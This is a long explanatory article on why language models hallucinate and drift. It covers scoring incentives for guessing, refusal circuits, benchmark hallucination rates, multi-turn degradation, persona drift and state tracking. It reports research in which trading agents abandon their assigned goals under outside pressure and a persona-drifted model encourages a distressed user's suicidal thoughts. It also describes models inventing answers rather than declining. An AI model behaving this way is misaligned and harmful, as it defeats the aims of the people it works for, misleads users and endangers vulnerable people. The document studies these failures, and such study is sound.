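The argument is about facts that are missing from the training data, not facts that appear in it once. It uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population is missing from a sample, which is to count the items that occur exactly once. If a thousand death notices include 200 people who are each mentioned in only one, roughly one in five further notices from the same source should be about somebody new. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it, and the model can only guess at those or decline to answer.

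The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, again has correction terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once), |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The third term can make the guaranteed error rate much lower than the singleton rate. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and a million examples, it subtracts almost 12 percentage points, leaving a guaranteed error rate of only about 8 percent. With a hundred million examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can achieve an error rate of about sr, so the bound can't be improved by much.

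The theorem assumes arbitrary facts, meaning that each answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but Oakshott's medal doesn't, because prizes correlate with field, country and length of career, and a model can learn those patterns. The patterns make a guess better than random, but also more convincing when it's wrong. Biographies also fit the framework poorly because it counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so one wrong date in three thousand words counts the same as an entirely invented life story.

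### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training should teach a model to decline when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Picking a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for declining.

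"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a guess has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better.

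| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams for humans have penalized wrong answers, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want this penalty added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would not be enough, because a model that declines to answer when unsure would still score worse on the other benchmarks.

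The arithmetic is right, but the causal claim is less secure. Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy is best for a test-taker who wants points, and they show that most of the tests they looked at have this form. They don't retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it hallucinates less. A forum post called *Abstention geometry* suggests other explanations for the same behaviour, namely that training on human preferences favours any answer over none, and that people rarely write "I don't know" in the text models learn from. Both could be true alongside the argument about benchmarks, and changing the benchmarks would address neither directly.

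### Whether any model could avoid it

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further than Kalai and colleagues and claim that every possible language model must hallucinate. Their main argument uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others. They list all computable models and all possible inputs, and define the "true" answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

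The construction works, but it proves less than it seems to. It defines the true answers so that they disagree with the models, and nothing connects those answers to facts about botanists or birthdays. It also counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues count as valid. Much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable comes from this difference in definition. Kalai and colleagues' definition is closer to what people mean by the word, since a chatbot that declines to answer hasn't made anything up.

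According to a second theorem in the same paper, each model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. The printed proof fails because it contradicts each model only once. At step k, it contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. Choosing models in an order that returns to each one infinitely often would repair the proof. Under the repaired theorem, declining to answer would still count as an error.

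The third argument concerns questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running. The proof again assumes that the model can't decline to answer, so it must say yes or no and will be wrong about infinitely many programs. These theorems do rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but few people expected one.

### What grounding supplies

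Missing facts are one cause of hallucination, and supplying them can help. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model responds. If the context includes a good obituary of Oakshott, the birth year it gives becomes by far the most likely continuation of "Oakshott was born in", even if the training text never mentioned her. A base model is very unlikely to get such a fact right on its own, but with RAG, one document containing it is enough if the search finds that document.

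Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, citing several studies, but they point out its limits. When a search finds nothing useful, the model still has to respond, and right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help a model count the Ds in a word that is already in the prompt. If the software retrieves a document that contains an error, such as the misprinted obituary, the answer can be faithful to the document and still be wrong.

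A model can even contradict a correct document it has been given. Nothing in the basic loop forces it to copy from the context. The document makes some words more likely, but patterns learned in training still affect every probability. If Oakshott declined a medal, the obituary makes "declined" more likely, but training on thousands of other biographies makes "received" likely before a medal too. Small chances of error also add up. If errors are independent, a summary with twenty facts, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, has only about a 36 percent chance of being right on all twenty.

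Mohsin and colleagues list three further difficulties with long inputs: limited room for retrieved passages, errors in ranking them, and a weak connection between what the software retrieves and what the model writes. Retrieving more passages doesn't reliably solve these problems because, they argue, the share of useful information falls as the search widens.

Some tests now check work against its sources. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks built on a dataset from the legal AI company Harvey. It checks each piece of work against the task's own documents and gives no credit if there is a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This is much harsher than deducting points, but the benchmark is aimed at faithfulness to the documents and reveals little about how accurately models recall facts from memory.

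Weak grounding is not the only cause of hallucination. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort the causes into data, training and generation, and they expect causes from different stages to combine. For example, biased training text and unlucky token sampling can produce an error together. Their survey covers only 30 of 157 candidate papers, and they excluded 58 because they couldn't get the full text. They also use the term "hallucination" loosely. One of their examples of hallucination from biased data is a model that suggests ravioli and whiskey in response to Arabic prompts. Those suggestions are a real fault, but they aren't false, and a search tool wouldn't obviously fix them.

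### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to find the causes of its output. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced such causes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They analyzed the model in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to go with a particular concept.

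Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers as saying that a question about something familiar activates a group of features, which suppress the circuit that produces a refusal.

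The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. Oakshott might appear in a few dozen lists of lichen records, which could be enough to activate the features for a known name and switch off the refusal. If no birth date is stored, the model produces a plausible one anyway. A completely unknown name would be more likely to leave the refusal on, which helps explain why a model may invent facts about minor figures but decline to discuss people who don't exist.

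Other work suggests that this isn't unique to Claude. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes a study by Ferrando and colleagues that found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They intervened on the features to check that they affected behaviour, but only in English. The post extends the test to Arabic. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and manipulating the features worked even on this wrong answer. So the features seem to control whether the model answers, and to have little to do with whether the answer is right.

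*Abstention geometry* cautions that although researchers can often read a quantity from a network's internal activity, this doesn't prove that the network uses it. For example, a model's activity may distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, but the model may still answer both kinds.

### Right answers that lose

The argument from singletons concerns missing information, but in some failures the right answer seems to be present in the model and still scores lower than a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a network updates an internal state, and only the last state determines the scores. When a model scored a wrong first token highest, they checked whether its middle layers favoured the right one over decoys, which were other answers of the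 same type, such as other cities when the question was about a birthplace.

Depending on the model and which of three decoding methods was used, the right token was readable in 23 to 43 percent of the failures. For a control method trained on shuffled labels, the figure was 10 to 15 percent, so some but not all of the apparent knowledge is an artefact. The methods often identified different failures as readable, and only 10 to 16 percent were readable with all three.

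Then they edited the final state, raising the support for the right token to the level typical of the same model's correct answers. This ranked the right token first in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but the complete answer was correct in only 30 to 38 percent, because a wrong name can start with the right token. The edit also requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can help locate the fault but can't help a user.

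For some questions, whether a model answered correctly also depended on the prompt format. Ruscio and Thompson copied the internal state about three-quarters of the way through the network from a prompt that worked into one that failed on the same question. The correct first token then became the most likely in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with at most 12 percent when the state came from a different question. These percentages are rough because there were only 18 to 45 such prompt pairs per model.

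The researchers have corrected an error that distorted several results in an earlier version of the paper. The models are much smaller than current commercial ones, but if the finding holds for larger models, "weak grounding" covers two different faults. A model may have no record of Oakshott's birthplace, in which case it needs a document, or it may have the birthplace stored but output a more common one, in which case a better-worded question might be enough.

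### Images that fall between two kinds

A diffusion model can also hallucinate by generating an image that falls between two clusters of training examples and belongs to neither. Researchers call this mode interpolation, because a mode in statistics is a region where examples cluster.

The cause lies in the noise-removal steps, where the network has to estimate which way to move an unfinished image to make it more like the training data. Suppose, for simplicity, that each training image is a single number and that these numbers cluster tightly around −1 and +1. An unfinished image slightly below zero should move down, and one slightly above zero should move up, so the correct push reverses abruptly around zero. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, the push (the slope of the log-probability) goes from about −95 at −0.05 to about +95 at +0.05.

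Networks tend to learn a smoother curve that passes gently through zero, so images near the middle get only a weak push in either direction. Some are still near the middle when the steps run out, and they come out as blends. A hand with an extra finger may be one of these blends, halfway between two ordinary hands, though nobody can confirm that from a single picture.

This fault differs from the invented birthday because the training images may have contained all the necessary information. The error comes from fitting a smooth function to a sharp boundary. Language models avoid the most literal form of this error because the software samples whole tokens. A generated biography can name the wrong city for Oakshott's birth, but sampling can't average Leeds and Aberdeen into a place halfway between them.

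### Rates in 2026

Any hallucination rate depends on the questions, on whether the model could search and on how declining is scored. AA-Omniscience, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, scores declining separately from answering wrongly. It began with 6,000 expert-level questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero. This is the penalty of 1 in the table of guesses, so guessing still raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

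The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model with a rate of 70 percent might still be right most of the time.

Version 1.1 came out in October 2026. Two of the leading models on it are useful to compare. Artificial Analysis gives two figures for each model. The other figures are calculated from these using its definitions, so they are approximate.

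| Percent of questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partial or declined | 37 | 10 |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11 | 69 |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy of any model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It would score about nine points higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers carried no penalty, but it scores eight points lower with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a 75 percent threshold, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2, assuming neither changed its behaviour to suit the new rule.

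Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. In September, on the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model that small presumably could answer few questions correctly and declined nearly all of them. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful.

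Artificial Analysis describes the benchmark as a measure of factual recall and doesn't mention web search, so these figures probably come from models answering from memory. A product that searches the web may do considerably better on the same questions. Leaked questions don't seem to have distorted the results. A tenth of the original set was public, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions are almost identical.

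Top scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a top score of 13. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. The current score of 54 is on a harder set of questions, because version 1.1 removed those that had become too easy.

Much of the gain seems to come from getting more answers right, and models still differ widely in how often they guess. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 percent, but figures from Artificial Analysis imply that it answered wrongly, rather than declining, on about 86 percent of the questions it didn't get right. Carbon's 11 percent is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument about incentives. These developers compete on largely the same benchmarks, yet at least one has evidently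 trained a model that often declines to answer and still gets most of the questions right.

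## Drift: loss of coherence over long outputs and conversations

Hallucination benchmarks usually grade each answer separately, so they can't detect when a chatbot contradicts itself, for example by giving Ruth Oakshott's birthplace as Leeds in the morning and Aberdeen in the afternoon. People use "drift" for at least six kinds of change over time, and not all of them concern coherence.

| Sense of "drift" | What changes | Compared with | Loss of coherence? |
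|---|---|---|---|
| Within one output | Facts, style or plan | Earlier passages | Yes |
| Across a conversation | Answers, or the task the chatbot works on | Earlier messages | Yes |
| Persona | The character the chatbot presents | Its usual character | Usually |
| Goal | What an agent works towards | Its original instructions | Yes |
| Between versions | The model itself | The previous version | No |
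| Concept drift | The data the model has to deal with | The data it trained on | No |

Drift between versions happens when a developer replaces the model behind a product and the same prompt starts to produce different answers, though each answer may be coherent. Concept drift is an older machine learning term for when the data change but the model stays the same. For example, a filter trained on phishing emails about lotteries gets worse when criminals switch to fake invoices.

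Persona drift is a borderline case because a chatbot's usual character comes mainly from post-training, and the conversation may contain no description of it. But a chatbot that starts as a polite assistant and ends as a prophet is also inconsistent with its earlier messages.

### One request in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known measurement of drift in conversation. ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, named it an outstanding paper.

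They took tasks with known answers and split each one into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one task, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later supplies the numbers. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

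Each task came in three forms: the original in one message, the pieces as a bullet list in one message, and the pieces spread over several messages. Results on the bullet list show how much harm the rewording does. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. They ran everything ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

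Models scored 95 percent as well with the bullet list as with the original, but when the pieces were spread across messages, they scored an average of 39 percent lower than with the original. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93 to 46. The scoring even slightly favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

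Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into two parts, using the spread of scores over the ten runs of each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

In split conversations, the models' aptitude fell by 16 percent and their unreliability rose by 112 percent. The paper concludes that models mostly keep their ability in this setting but become much less reliable.

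The fall in average scores is well supported, but its division into lost aptitude and increased unreliability is less so. Four of the six tasks allow only a score of 0 or 100. If a model gets a question right in eight runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability on that question are both 100, and they are still 100 if it gets the question right in only two. Accuracy could therefore fall from 80 to 20 percent without changing either measure. The loss of aptitude looks minor partly because aptitude measures only a model's best runs.

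Random token sampling explains only part of the unreliability. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from about 18 points to 3 when it got the whole task at once, but only from 41 to 32 when the task came in pieces, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when the task came in pieces. Even with the simulated user's temperature also set to 0, about 30 points of unreliability remained.

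This result only partly fits the slow decline that "drift" suggests. In a smaller test on 31 tasks, two messages were enough to raise GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 points to 49. These tasks were more complex than average, so two messages might do less damage on simple ones. The models' tendency to commit to an early answer and then rely on it too much does resemble drift.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the problem to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, rather than to a loss of capability. This explanation fits Jay's first message, which nobody could answer correctly. It is less convincing for the last message, because by then the model has all the information that it uses successfully when given it in a bullet list.

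### Repeats on newer models

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Part of that improvement may come from a change of baseline, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the bullet list, while the 39 percent was relative to the original wording. Against the bullet list, the old loss would have been roughly 36 percent.

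Search tools don't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that each require several linked facts, split them across several messages, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, including OpenAI's 5.6 Luna. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct one. Without retrieval, splitting the question cut scores by 17 percent. With retrieval, scores were higher overall, but splitting still cut them by 11.7 percent when the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 percent when it searched with only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47 percent.

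Handa and Azad trace these losses to two faults. Sometimes the conversational wording spoils the search, so the model never gets the right documents. Other times the search succeeds, but the model fails to combine evidence from different messages. Only the second fault is a loss of coherence in the model's own output, so even their smaller figures partly measure failed searches.

Scores can also fall over a conversation because of how answers are graded. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups. But the model that graded the answers couldn't see tool results from earlier parts of the conversation, so it may have treated correct information that Opus reused as unsupported. The researchers say they can't attribute the drop to the conversation itself.

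### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

Persona drift is harder to score because there is no right answer to compare it with. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured it inside the networks of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. For every character, they averaged the network's internal activity during its answers, which gave a long list of numbers called a vector. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

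Assistant Axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the characters

A response's position on this axis indicates how assistant-like the network's activity was. Shifting the activity along the axis also changes the model's behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it, but it gave its birthplace as São Paulo after they pushed its activity away from the assistant end. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose.

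To look for drift, researchers had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near the assistant end, while messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away.

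Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one. A conversation about the chatbot's inner life may drift mainly because each message asks for something a little stranger. If so, a plain request might bring the assistant back, although users choose their messages partly in reaction to earlier replies.

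Movement along the axis matters because it is correlated with harmful answers. The researchers asked Qwen to play a character in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The first response's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the second response was harmful. Distance from the assistant doesn't fully explain the harmful answers, since Qwen gave more of them when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though the two characters were about equally far away.

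A very stable persona can have its own faults. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) finds recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 less coherent in character than older ones, but finds the older ones more templated and generic. This is one reader's impression, but it suggests that consistency of character can turn into mode collapse, which belongs with mimicry.

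### Agents that change goals

An agent, which acts through tools over many steps, can drift even when its writing seems normal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received emails and news articles that pushed them toward a different goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch.

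The main score compares the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, with and without pressure:

goal drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

If an agent invests 80 percent in low-emission companies when left alone and 60 percent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and the researchers count an increase under pressure as zero. A separate score covers inaction, or stocks that the agent should have sold but kept.

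After 30 rounds of trading under pressure, agents told to maximize profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A sentence reminding the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both groups.

A harder test first gave agents a temporary goal, for up to 64 rounds or more than 90,000 tokens, then required them to return to their original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no measurable wrong investments in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. These scores are a poor guide to current agents because all four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues warn that the test was already too easy for the best of them.

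Much longer runs can expose failures that this test would miss. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up to the trading experiments, cites Vending-Bench, where even capable models can fail catastrophically when running a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens.

A conversation has no budget to track, so researchers need a more indirect measure of how far it has departed from the user's aim. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* (2025) proposes the Intent Drift Score, which combines signals about meaning, structure and timing. On dialogue and planning benchmarks, its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, and it detected drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE. That is a fairly low bar, since BLEU and ROUGE measure word overlap with a reference text and weren't designed to find drift. The score can also move in only one direction as a conversation grows, which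 suits an alarm but means it can't show a conversation returning to its purpose.

### Drift in video and speech

Drift is visible in generated video. Some video generators are autoregressive, meaning they produce a few frames at a time and use them as context for the next few. A small error in an early batch therefore becomes part of the context for later ones. If each batch were 1 percent brighter than the one before, the picture would be about twice as bright after 70 batches, though few viewers would notice the change from one batch to the next. Long videos can lose sharpness and colour accuracy in this way, or a face can gradually turn into someone else's. A generated biography can drift just as gradually, but readers have to remember earlier pages to notice.

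Many diffusion models generate every frame of a clip together, which avoids this chain of errors. This also limits the length of the clip, so a longer video still requires joining clips together.

In speech models, drift can end in gibberish. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and talk at the same time, and examines two mechanisms of collapse. In one, the opening of the conversation drops out of the context. In the other, repeated sounds in the context make further repetition more likely. One of the study's thresholds for gibberish is an average uncertainty of 2 nats about the next token, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among seven options. By that point a listener would hear a loss of structure, but the cause lies much earlier in the conversation.

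### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a split request is to repeat it. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and averaged the scores over four kinds of task:

| How the model got the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Bullet list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
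| One piece per message, then everything in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything in the bullet list, yet both models do much worse than with the bullet list alone. The main difference is that the context still includes the earlier conversation, with the model's own wrong answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini with methods that differed only in whether the model could still see this history. The results fit the idea that models anchor on the history, separately from any trouble they have with tasks split across messages.

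This supports Laban and colleagues' advice that users collect all their requirements into one message and start a new chat. Warning the model in the system prompt that the conversation might be incomplete and run over several turns raised scores by only about 1 percent. Repetition worked much better in some of Handa and Azad's tests, where it nearly closed the gap for some search methods.

Further training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that baseline models' performance fell by at least 31 percent when their tasks arrived in pieces, and that its training method recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss. After this training, the smallest model did worse on tasks given in a single message. The tests use artificially split tasks, so it is less clear how much ordinary conversations would improve.

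For persona drift, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which stops the network's activity from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to h, which moves the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, the formula changes nothing.

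Applying capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks. That percentage comes from prompts written to push a model into a harmful character, so it doesn't measure drift over a long conversation. In a case study closer to that problem, Llama drifted over many turns with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this behavior. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it is a tool for developers.

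### Correct facts, lost meaning

In *Measuring Semantic Fidelity*, Jacobs (2025) argues that when a model repeatedly rewrites or summarizes a text, its meaning, intent and purpose can erode while the facts stay correct. Jacobs calls what is lost "semantic fidelity" and proposes that neither fact-checking nor a coherence test would find this kind of drift.

Suppose Oakshott's obituary says that she refused a medal because the society wouldn't admit her assistant. A summary says that she refused a medal over a disagreement with the society, and a summary of that summary says that she declined a medal. Every version is true and consistent with itself, but the last one leaves out why she refused, which is what made the story worth telling.

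The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is slight. Jacobs presents the work as an early working note and offers rules of thumb, such as keeping the original as a fixed baseline and testing a text over repeated rewrites. The note's published description mentions no experimental results. A simple test would be to have people read the original and the tenth rewrite, then answer questions about what happened and why. Without such a test, it's hard to tell semantic drift from ordinary omission, which *HAD* already counts as a failure of faithfulness.

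### Whether drift is a separate failure

Drift might just be another name for hallucination, and some research on chatbot memory supports this. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya (2026), in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, sort memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. They tested Qwen3-32B, with a system for retrieving past conversations, on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. It answered 24.9 percent correctly. Three people labelled the results and agreed closely (kappa = 0.91).

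In omission cases, the model admitted that it couldn't find the answer, a problem that better retrieval could fix. The model sometimes confabulated even when the right answer was in the context. Commission presumably means adding details, and distortion means altering them. None of the four errors has to develop gradually, despite the taxonomy's name, and a confabulated answer that contradicts a supplied chat history is a faithfulness hallucination. *HaluMem* (2025) studies memory errors, which it calls hallucinations, in conversations that average more than a thousand turns per user.

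Other cases of drift are harder to classify as hallucination. When an agent told to cut emissions buys shares in an oil company, the purchase can't be false because it isn't a claim. A persona that turns mystical may make no claims that anyone could check. A true sentence can also break coherence. The second birthplace given for Oakshott might be the correct one, but it would still contradict the first.

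A full context window partly explains the drift in the speech models, since one of their two problems is that the opening of the conversation drops out, but it doesn't explain most of the other evidence. All of Laban and colleagues' tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens of context, and most fitted within 8,000. Length alone didn't cause the drift Arike and colleagues found, because most of it disappeared when they replaced the long period under a temporary goal with a single message of the same length that only repeated one token.

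*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the relevant history, so no information was missing, but the model still failed 36 of 306 questions. The researchers attribute 16 of those failures to state drift, in which the model has all the facts but doesn't build a correct picture of the situation from them. When they turned on the model's reasoning mode for 50 questions, its score went from 84 to 76 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. A larger context window might help the speech models, but it wouldn't help with Jay's snowballs, which take five short messages to describe.

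## Why drift happens: state tracking, attention and error feedback

A model can drift even when all the relevant facts are still in its context, so lost text can't be the only cause. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The model may be bad at tracking a situation that changes step by step, it may give too little weight to the early parts of its context, or it may continue the pattern of its own mistakes. Each explanation has experimental support, but most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, so it is hard to say how much each one matters in an ordinary chat.

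### Five cups and a ball

Someone puts a ball under the second of five cups in a row, then swaps the cups two at a time. A model reads the list of swaps and has to say where the ball is, without writing anything else first.

| Swap | Position of the ball | Position if the first swap never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
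| 4 and 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last swap affects the answer in the right-hand column but not in the middle one. Looking at each swap separately doesn't show which ones matter, so a person would follow the ball through the list, which takes one step per swap.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens in its context in parallel. The tokens pass through a fixed stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A longer list of swaps increases the work within each layer but not the number of layers.

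A network could find the ball faster by combining swaps than by following the ball through them one at a time. Two consecutive swaps combine into a single rearrangement of the cups, even if the ball's position is not yet known. The network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Longer sequences still need more rounds, but the number grows slowly. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty.

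*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes the limit using two classes of problem from complexity theory. TC0 contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The layers can be very wide, and a unit can respond to how many of its inputs are on, for example by switching on only if at least ten are. NC1 contains the problems that a circuit can solve if the number of layers is allowed to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method.

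Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Tracking five objects through any sequence of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC1. If the two classes differ, no such transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for sequences of every length. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Some tracking problems are easier. For example, finding the state of a light switch after many flips is in TC0, because it depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

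State-space models are an alternative to transformers that carry a running state from token to token. Merrill and colleagues prove that the common versions have the same limit as transformers. Older recurrent networks don't have this limit, and in the paper's experiments one with a single layer learned to track the objects.

The theorem is about lists of every length, so it explains less about real failures than it might seem. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 32 layers could handle about four billion swaps, far more than fit in any model's context. A real network may need several layers per round, but limited depth alone wouldn't explain a failure on ten swaps.

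Models also fail at tasks within the limit. A transformer can in theory add up a list of numbers in one pass, because addition is in TC0. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), even the very large DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably look up and add more than six numbers without writing out steps. Trained models seem to have a tighter limit than the architecture imposes.

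### What the network does instead

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned transformers to track shuffled objects. They then overwrote parts of each network's internal activity to see which affected the answer, and trained small classifiers to read the current arrangement from each layer. They found no evidence of the pattern these tests would show if a network followed the objects one shuffle at a time.

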